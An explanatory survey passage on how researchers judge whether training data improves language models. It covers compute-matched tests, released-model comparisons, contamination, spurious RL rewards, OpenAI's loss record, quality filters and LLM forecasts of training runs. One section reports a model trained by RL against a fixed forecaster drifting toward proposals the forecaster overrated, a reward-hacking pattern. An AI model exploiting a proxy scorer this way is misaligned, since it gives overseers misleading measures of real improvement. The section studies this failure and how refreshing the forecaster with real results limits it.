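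Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if rules derived from attribution do not beat selection methods that need less compute, when both are tested on new data with the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rule. In the test they propose, researchers would find a rule in one collection of 10 billion tokens and use it to select 10 billion tokens from another to train a 1-billion-parameter model. If finding the rule takes as much compute as training on 4 billion tokens, and a simple classifier takes as much as training on half a billion, the team using the classifier could train on 13.5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The rule would have to beat that longer run on tasks not used to discover it, with at least three seeds for each method and almost no loss on other benchmarks.

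This test is strict because it counts all the compute spent on finding a rule against a single training run. If developers used the rule in ten runs, each run's share would be a tenth as large. Matlin and colleagues propose the comparison but report no experiments of their own.

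## What comparisons between released models can and cannot show

The test that Matlin and colleagues propose would require new training runs, like most of the experiments described so far. But developers have already released hundreds of language models that anyone can run and score, including some far larger than academic researchers could afford to train repeatedly. Researchers can compare these models without training any themselves. If models with more code in their training data score higher on some benchmark, the code might be the reason.

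Released models often differ in size, training data, optimiser, learning rate and later tuning all at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the data. Suppose a small model trained on old data scores 50 and a large model trained on new data scores 62. To learn how much the new data contributed, we would also need the score of a small model trained on the new data. If that score were 60, the data would explain most of the difference, and if it were 52, size would. Usually nobody has trained that model. DataDecide trained every recipe at the same sizes and with the same settings to avoid this problem.

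Comparing more models helps only if their features vary separately, and they often change together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an acceleration that came when developers began, within a few months, to use more computation to answer questions, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Statistical adjustment can't easily separate the effects of changes that arrived together, and it can't account for changes that developers keep secret.

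### Predicting scores from published recipes

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They used only *base models*, which have only been pretrained, so later tuning could not affect the comparison. For each model they recorded the size, number of training tokens, details of the architecture and, where known, the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic papers in the training data.

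Many developers don't publish how much of each type of text is in their training data, so Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted the texts by type. For the models whose real share of web text they knew, that share had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web text in the model's output.

They then fitted decision trees that predict a model's benchmark scores, first from its size and token count alone and then with the other features added. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting:

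| Benchmark | Size and tokens only | With other features |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday descriptions) | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge, five worked examples in the prompt) | 3.97 | 3.54 |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced prediction error by 3 to 28 per cent. Some of these features describe architecture, but the data features mattered more. The reduction may be smaller for new models, because Liu and colleagues chose the features by how much each lowered the error on these same 92 models. A feature can also improve a prediction just by indicating which family a model belongs to.

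The clearest pattern was that models with more than about 20 to 25 per cent code in their training data tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language benchmarks. A share of 15 to 25 per cent looked like a reasonable compromise. Models whose output resembled web text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Liu and colleagues checked both patterns by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of Dolma, for 10 billion tokens each. About 8 per cent code was best for language tasks alone and 15 to 25 per cent for language and programming together, as the comparison of released models had suggested. The TruthfulQA results mostly agreed too, although a model trained on 50 per cent web text had a slightly lower loss than one trained on 30 per cent. These runs covered the first tenth of a normal training schedule, so they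 support the patterns only modestly. Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments, and offer their method as a way to find hypotheses to test.

### Choosing text by the losses of existing models

One can also learn from released models without knowing what they trained on. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the losses of 90 models on text from 9,841 websites and looked for sites where a low loss went with a good benchmark score. Let $y_k$ be model $k$'s error on the benchmark and $x_{k,j}$ its loss on text from site $j$. The site's coefficient is

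$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \ne l} \operatorname{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\big[\operatorname{rank}_j(x_{k,j}) - \operatorname{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\big],$$

where rank 1 is the lowest loss on that site. Suppose three models have benchmark errors of 60, 40 and 20 per cent. If their loss ranks on one site are 3, 2 and 1, the coefficient is 8. If their ranks on another are 2, 3 and 1, it is 4, so the first site is the better choice. The algorithm takes all the text from the site with the highest coefficient, then from the next, until it has enough. A small classifier trained on the selected sites then picks out individual pages.

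A high coefficient doesn't show that training on the site would help. Large models usually predict most text better and also score higher, so size alone can produce a positive coefficient for almost any site. The method relies on differences between sites instead. Thrush and colleagues justify it by assuming that benchmark error has the form

$$y = f\Big(\sum_j \theta_j x_j + \varepsilon\Big),$$

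with $f$ increasing, $\varepsilon$ random noise and no negative weights $\theta_j$. Training on the sites in proportion to their weights then directly minimises the sum that determines the error. But this assumes that a pattern found across existing models also holds when someone changes a new model's data.

Thrush and colleagues tested that assumption by training 160-million-parameter models, each on 3.2 billion tokens chosen by a different selection method. They ranked the methods on eight benchmarks, five of which were versions of LAMBADA in different languages. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for random selection. A hand-designed classifier averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter and 1.38 when they chose the language to suit each benchmark. They used hyperparameters tuned on random data for every method, which should, if anything, have favoured random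 selection.

They also published a plan for larger experiments before running them. On unfiltered web text, their method beat the hand-designed classifier on a combined score from 22 benchmarks, and its advantage grew as model size increased to 1.4 billion parameters. On text that others had already filtered heavily, it brought no benefit. This was partly foreseeable from the coefficients. Rescaled as correlations, they ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the unfiltered pool but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered one, so there was little basis for preferring some sites over others.

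This is much stronger causal evidence than the correlations alone, because the researchers changed the data and trained new models. But it supports the selection as a whole and doesn't show that any particular website helps.

### Practice on the benchmark's task

Both studies use benchmark scores, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) argues that comparing models by these scores is misleading because some models have been trained more on the task being tested. Newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pretraining compute, but this may not mean that developers have found better data or methods. Developers who know a benchmark's format can train on similar material, such as multiple-choice questions, without including any of the test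 questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating.

To correct for differences in how much models had practiced the test task, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gave every model the same practice before testing it. They report that old and new models then follow the same scaling law on MMLU. Performance also starts to rise at a much smaller model size, so smaller models had seemed to lack the ability partly because they were unfamiliar with the task. Models trained with more compute still did better after the adjustment, so the extra practice had not simply brought every model to the same score.

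Practice material raises the score, as leaked test questions do, but the gain doesn't show that a new model knows more history or learns more from each unit of compute. The same problem may affect the comparison of 92 models. Liu and colleagues noticed that some recent models trained on synthetic text, such as Microsoft's Phi, generate unusually many question words, and that models that generate more of these words did better on ARC Challenge, a science test. Practice at answering questions could explain the higher scores even if these models know no more science than the others.

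### Random rewards and remembered questions

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a developer supplies problems and an answer key, and the model earns a reward for each correct answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested whether the correct answers in the key cause the model's score to rise by replacing the real rewards with random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

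Rewarding correct answers appears to add 29.1 points to Qwen's score when compared with the untrained model, but 7.7 points when compared with training on random rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse, so a team that studied only Qwen could have wrongly concluded that random rewards help models in general. Even with Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

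Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math's scores. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to *clipping*, a limit on how far one training update can change the probability of a token. They argue that clipping reinforces habits the model already has, and Qwen2.5-Math has a useful habit of reasoning in program code. Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems during training. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that did not overlap with the training data, only correct rewards gave a stable improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar.

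Contamination may not be the whole explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, another group calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. It also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributed to the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that used strings of random tokens as "problems" and assigned rewards at random. The result for an OLMo 2 model depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Apparently, an instruction can bring out abilities a model already has from pretraining, and random updates can sometimes strengthen them. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the cause of the gains remains an open question.

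Leaked test questions can inflate scores whether they enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports on models of up to 344 million parameters whose pretraining text included copies of the MATH test. Scores rose with the number of copies because the models memorised the test rather than improving at mathematics. Even one copy pushed the loss below the minimum that a scaling law predicted for a model of any size trained on clean data. More training on fresh text reduced the effect.

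Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Outsiders usually cannot check a released model for this overlap themselves, because measuring it directly requires the training data.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

A developer's own record of loss avoids some of these problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well successive OpenAI base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of training. It uses *log-perplexity*, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right token, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence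 post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce important results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities ($e^{-0.99}$ and so on) of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the right token.

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

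Better data could explain part of this. The test text is code, so raising the share of code in the training mixture would probably lower the loss even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code as the kind of unglamorous choice that may still bring gains, but nothing in the record shows that OpenAI changed that share.

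Algorithms and compute are equally plausible explanations. Commenting on the METR analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used untapped computing power. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. It would produce a sudden drop without any unusual discovery about data.

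The measurement might also be partly at fault. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, perhaps without correcting for it. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises. That could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but a change made in 2024 does not explain a break in 2026.

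Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so reinforcement learning cannot explain a difference in loss between two models. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar record for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time. Because loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, it misses much of what makes a finished model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The capability indexes also do not show the same break as the loss. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet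 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

An outsider can therefore tell that OpenAI's base models have become much better at predicting this sample of code, but not how much of the improvement came from data. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. That would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of more efficient ones, but better data and better algorithms would both still lower the loss for the same compute. To separate those two, OpenAI would have to train a model on the old data with the new algorithms, or on the new data with the old algorithms, and publish its loss.

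## What practitioners expect, and how well forecasts hold up

Developers make most decisions about data before running any controlled comparison. They read some documents and think they look useful, or remember that a source helped an earlier model. Some now ask a language model to forecast the result. Researchers have checked such judgements against training runs and found that even plausible ones are often wrong.

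### Documents that people rate highly

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the DCLM web collection, compares human judgments of document quality with the usefulness of automatic filters. Sixteen annotators judged 499 documents, and the researchers measured how well several filters agreed with them. AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a document is helpful, agreed best, with an AUC of about 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5).

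It did not select the best training data, however. These are results for 1-billion-parameter models on Core, the paper's main average over many benchmarks:

| Filter | Text it keeps | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic cleaning | – | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that other pages are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| AskLLM | Documents a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Text a small model predicts well | 29.0 |
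| fastText classifier | Text resembling instruction data and popular Reddit explanations | 30.2 |

AskLLM's selection still did better than text without a quality filter, so the annotators' opinions probably had some value, but they were a poor guide to which filter was best. The researchers say they could not study run-to-run variation enough, so gaps of half a point mean little. People also judge one document at a time, so they miss overlap between documents.

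The fastText classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. Developers had usually taken the good examples from reputable sources such as Wikipedia and books. In 7-billion-parameter models, a classifier trained on Wikipedia gave a Core score of 35.7, and one trained on a mixture like the one used for GPT-3 gave 37.5. A more unusual choice, OpenHermes answers and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, gave 41.0. RefinedWeb, a public web dataset made without such a classifier, scored 36.9, so selecting pages like Wikipedia may have been slightly worse than using no such classifier.

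One possible reason is that the winning examples, like many benchmarks, consist of questions with answers. Exact copies of test questions do not explain the result, because when the researchers removed text that matched MMLU and HellaSwag questions and retrained, scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag. But practice at answering questions could account for part of the gain.

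### Good sources that do not help

Many developers mix web text with sources that have a good reputation. The *DataComp-LM* researchers tested this by replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, program code and answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They did this for four web datasets, again with 1-billion-parameter models:

| Web dataset | Core, web text only | Core, one third replaced |
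|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The curated sources helped the three weaker datasets and hurt the strongest one. A developer who saw Wikipedia and books improve a model trained on C4 would have been wrong to expect the same gain after switching to a better filter. Core is only an average, though, and the researchers still added large collections of code and mathematics for their final 7-billion-parameter model because they wanted it to do both.

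Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models, reports that training on arXiv papers often doesn't help small models and can make them worse, even though the papers contain a great deal of knowledge. The playbook attributes this to the papers being highly specialised and written in a narrow academic style.

On more theoretical grounds, it seems reasonable to expect that a model trained on more *interventional* data, such as records of randomized experiments, would get better at judging what causes what. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who take it may recover less often than those who don't, even though the drug helps. Records of an experiment that assigned the drug at random would show its true effect.

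Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this with artificial worlds in which raising one quantity raises a second, but a hidden cause makes the two move in opposite directions. Xun trained small language models (26 million parameters) on records from many worlds and varied the share of interventional examples. Xun then asked the models what would happen to the second quantity if someone set the first to a given value.

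| Share of interventional training examples | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds with the right direction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Results did not improve steadily with more interventional data. Each figure appears to be a proportion of ten worlds, which would make its standard error about 0.15, so the test could have missed a modest trend.

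The prompts mattered much more. Each contained four records from the world in question. In a larger test with 50 worlds, all the models trained on interventional examples only. The model whose prompts held ordinary observations, in both training and testing, got the direction right in 7 worlds and backwards in 29. A model whose prompts held interventional records got it right in 41 worlds and backwards in 4. A third model, whose prompts held both kinds of record, got it right in 18. Xun then deleted the ordinary observations from the third model's test prompts, without retraining it, and it got the direction right in 7 of the 9 worlds tested. The model had learned something useful from the data that the original test could not detect.

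At 0.93 billion parameters, the prompts still affected how often models reversed the direction. But even with purely interventional prompts, the larger model got only 14 of 50 worlds right and mostly predicted almost no effect. We can't estimate from these toy problems how experimental records would affect a model trained on ordinary text.

### Asking a language model to forecast a run

Language models have learned from many papers and logs about training, so they might predict results better than people can. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs. Each model received the first 20 per cent of a run's loss or reward curve, the settings, a description and parts of the code. It then predicted the curve at eight later points.

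The simplest forecast repeats the last value seen. If $e_r$ is a forecaster's average error on run $r$ and $e_r^0$ is the error of repeating the last value, the *skill* for that run is

$$S_r = 1 - \frac{e_r}{e_r^0}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and anything less accurate than that has a negative skill. For groups of runs, the researchers took the geometric mean of the error ratios and subtracted it from 1. They also tested eight baselines, including formulas fitted to the curve, general forecasting models and predictors trained on past runs. LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates learning curves from the numbers alone, was usually the best of the curve fitters.

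| Kind of run | Two strong language models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, loss | 0.66–0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, loss | 0.63–0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.35–0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by individual users | 0.30–0.31 | 0.07 |

A skill of 0.70 means the error is about 30 per cent of the error from simply repeating the last value. On smooth pretraining curves, the language models had little advantage over a program that knew nothing about the experiment. They did better on noisy reward curves, and all methods did badly on sparsely logged public runs. No method reliably predicted failures. When a run was 2 per cent of the budget away from failing, the best language models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run 73 per cent of the time. When it was 10 per cent away, they did so only 61 to 67 per cent of the time.

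These results are of limited use for choosing data. The runs differ in learning rate, model size, batch size and length as well as data, so a good average score does not show that a model can predict the effect of a data intervention. The forecasts also can't be made until a fifth of the run is complete, so they can help a developer stop a bad run early but not decide beforehand which dataset to collect. When Zhao and colleagues kept the curve and settings the same and added the description or the code, the forecasts did not consistently improve. Most of those texts contained little that was specific to one run.

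Another experiment comes closer to testing whether forecasters can predict the effect of an intervention. The researchers trained 72 models with 124 million parameters each, half of them with a code change that stopped the word embeddings from learning after step 150. The forecasters saw only a part of the training curve from before the change took effect. After reading a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible part was right in 46 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

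The forecast is impressive, but all 36 pairs concern the same change, repeated with different seeds, learning rates and schedules. Anyone who understands training would expect a model to do worse when part of it stops learning. It is harder to predict whether another billion tokens of legal text will help, because the effect depends on the rest of the data.

Showing the models similar past runs improved their forecasts more than giving them tools and extra time. Adding the full curves of the three most similar runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39 per cent, while tools and extra time raised the models' forecasting skill by at most 0.11. A developer who wants better forecasts should therefore keep good records of past runs, including the recipe used for each.

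### When the forecasts become the target

A forecaster can look accurate until someone starts to act on its predictions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, asked language models to propose changes to a training setup, then carried them out and measured the loss. The proposals covered architecture, the training objective and optimisation, but not the choice of data, so the results apply to data only by analogy.

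These are the results for ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training on forecasts | 17.1 | 39.2% |

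Without records of earlier experiments, more than half of GPT-6-sol's proposals did harm. Its average gain was still positive because the gains from successful proposals outweighed the losses from the rest. With records, its proposals were less likely to do harm but no better on average. The trained Qwen model's proposals failed more often than GPT-6-sol's did with records, yet their average gain was almost three times as large. Failure rate alone is therefore a poor measure of judgement, particularly for a developer who can test several ideas and keep only the best.

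The last row comes from reinforcement learning. The researchers estimated that testing every proposal made during that training would have taken around a million GPU hours, so they used GPT-6-sol to forecast each proposal's gain from a set of past results. They rewarded the Qwen model for proposals with high forecast gains. In one version, the forecaster used the same 100 results throughout. In the other, the researchers regularly tested some of the highest-rated proposals and added the real results to the set.

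At step 16, the forecaster with fixed records correctly ranked 72 per cent of pairs of proposals. By step 128, it ranked only 37 per cent correctly, which is worse than chance. With updated records, the figure stayed between 61 and 69 per cent.

The proposals had changed while the forecaster stayed the same. Training favours proposals that the forecaster rates highly, including those it overrates, so overrated proposals become more common among the ones it has to assess. For example, it predicted that one change to the optimiser of NanoChat, a small open model, would help, but the change did harm. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals that used this change rose from 30 to 79 per cent by step 64. After one update with real results, the share fell to 8 per cent.

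The same thing could happen with data. Suppose a developer uses a predictor built from last year's results to score possible purchases, and suppliers learn which features raise the score. They will then produce more data with those features, including data that the predictor overrates. If the analogy holds, the developer needs to keep training on some of the highest-scoring data and correct the predictor when the results fall short of its predictions. Lin and colleagues found that checking the highest-rated proposals produced an average gain of 17.1, compared with 10.8 for checking the same number of random ones.

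### Testing a dataset late in training

Developers can also test a dataset on a model that has already done most of its training. Open projects such as OLMo 3 and Marin do this before they adopt a dataset. They continue training one copy of the model on ordinary text and another on a mixture that includes the new data, while the learning rate falls towards zero as it would at the end of a real run. This takes far less compute than a full run, and the model is already good enough to show differences on benchmarks where small models score no better than chance.

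A test like this measures the data's effect late in training, in one proportion and on one model. It is weaker evidence of their effect when used from the start, when the model has more to learn and the run may repeat the data many times. Both copies also have to use the same training code, as in any comparison of data.

In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) of Baidu describe how an error in the training code can look like a problem with the data. They write that engineers usually rely on intuition to infer from a bad benchmark score what is wrong with the training data. In their first case, they continued pretraining an existing model. Nearly all its scores improved, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from about 47 to 25. An obvious explanation was that the new data had weakened the model's reasoning.

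When they read the answers, they found that the model often gave the right one and then kept writing. The training program had left out the loss on the marker that ends a text, so the model was no longer learning when to stop. They restored that loss, trained on the same data again and got a score of 66. A developer who saw only the first run would have concluded that the data caused a 22-point drop. The corrected run ended 19 points above the model's starting score, though some of that gain may come from learning to stop properly.

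In their second case, changing the data did help. The model was tested on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. In 128 attempts per problem, it solved only two of the 2025 problems and none of the 2026 ones. The researchers labelled the problems by the operations they require, such as counting, comparing cases or keeping track of constraints, and looked for combinations on which the model failed. They selected artificial training problems with the same combinations. After training on these, the model solved eight problems from each year at least once, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

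Those figures compare the model before and after the extra training, so they do not separate the benefit of choosing problems by weakness from the benefit of more practice at mathematics. Separating them would require a comparison with training on random problems. The two cases do show why reading a model's answers before changing its data is useful, since the engineers could not tell from the score alone whether the model had failed at reasoning or at stopping.

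### Buying data and checking whether it worked

In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues published interviews with 53 people who built AI systems for high-stakes uses in India, parts of Africa and the United States. Ninety-two per cent of them had experienced what the researchers called data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes further trouble later in a project. The researchers blamed this partly on a culture that valued work on models more than work on data.

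Large developers now spend heavily on data. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarises The Information's reporting on Mercor, an American company that hires experts to produce training data and evaluate models. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was \$614 million, up 70 per cent from a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from foundation model developers, and its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These sales show that developers expect the data to help, but not how much it helped.

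Chinese developers have also turned to buying data. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that ByteDance, which used to rely on data from its own apps, now buys large amounts from outside. In August 2026 it combined purchasing and evaluation in one company-wide department. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex piece of work. At these prices, 10,000 records of user actions cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

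According to 硅星人, buyers have begun to calculate the return on these purchases by training with and without a supplier's data, and they blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be a mess. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) likewise reports that buyers test suppliers one by one and permanently drop the bad ones. The second article takes several of its facts from 硅星人, so the two accounts are not independent, and both rely heavily on unnamed insiders.

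Z Finance also describes much weaker checks, with developers often looking through a sample or trying the data on a very small model. One company may find a batch useful while another finds it useless. Both could be right, since they already own different data, or one of them may have gotten a misleading result by chance.

Checking data by eye can fail completely if the supplier knows where the buyer will look. In one order worth 5 million yuan, the buyer paid 50 yuan for each question and answer on law, medicine or programming. After several layers of subcontractors took their share, the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan for each. Buyers typically check 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so the contractors prepared the first 5 per cent carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. A random sample of only five records would almost certainly have revealed the scripted filler,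 but it would not have shown whether even the careful records were worth training on.

Buyers can also have weak reasons for purchasing data. A purchasing manager told Z Finance that the data budget was already approved and that buying more would surely not make the results worse, though the experiments with hospital records and DCLM-Baseline show that it can. Some suppliers also publish deliberately hard benchmarks, then sell data to raise scores on them. If a buyer tests the data on the supplier's benchmark, a higher score may reflect only practice for that test.

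Training with and without a supplier's data is a much better check, but a single pair of runs can easily mislead. Suppose a supplier's data truly add 2 points and scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. A buyer who permanently drops any supplier whose data don't raise the score in one pair of runs would lose about one in four suppliers this useful. Testing suppliers one at a time also shares a weakness with the leave-one-out effect, because two suppliers that sell nearly the same useful material can both look worthless, and a buyer may drop both.
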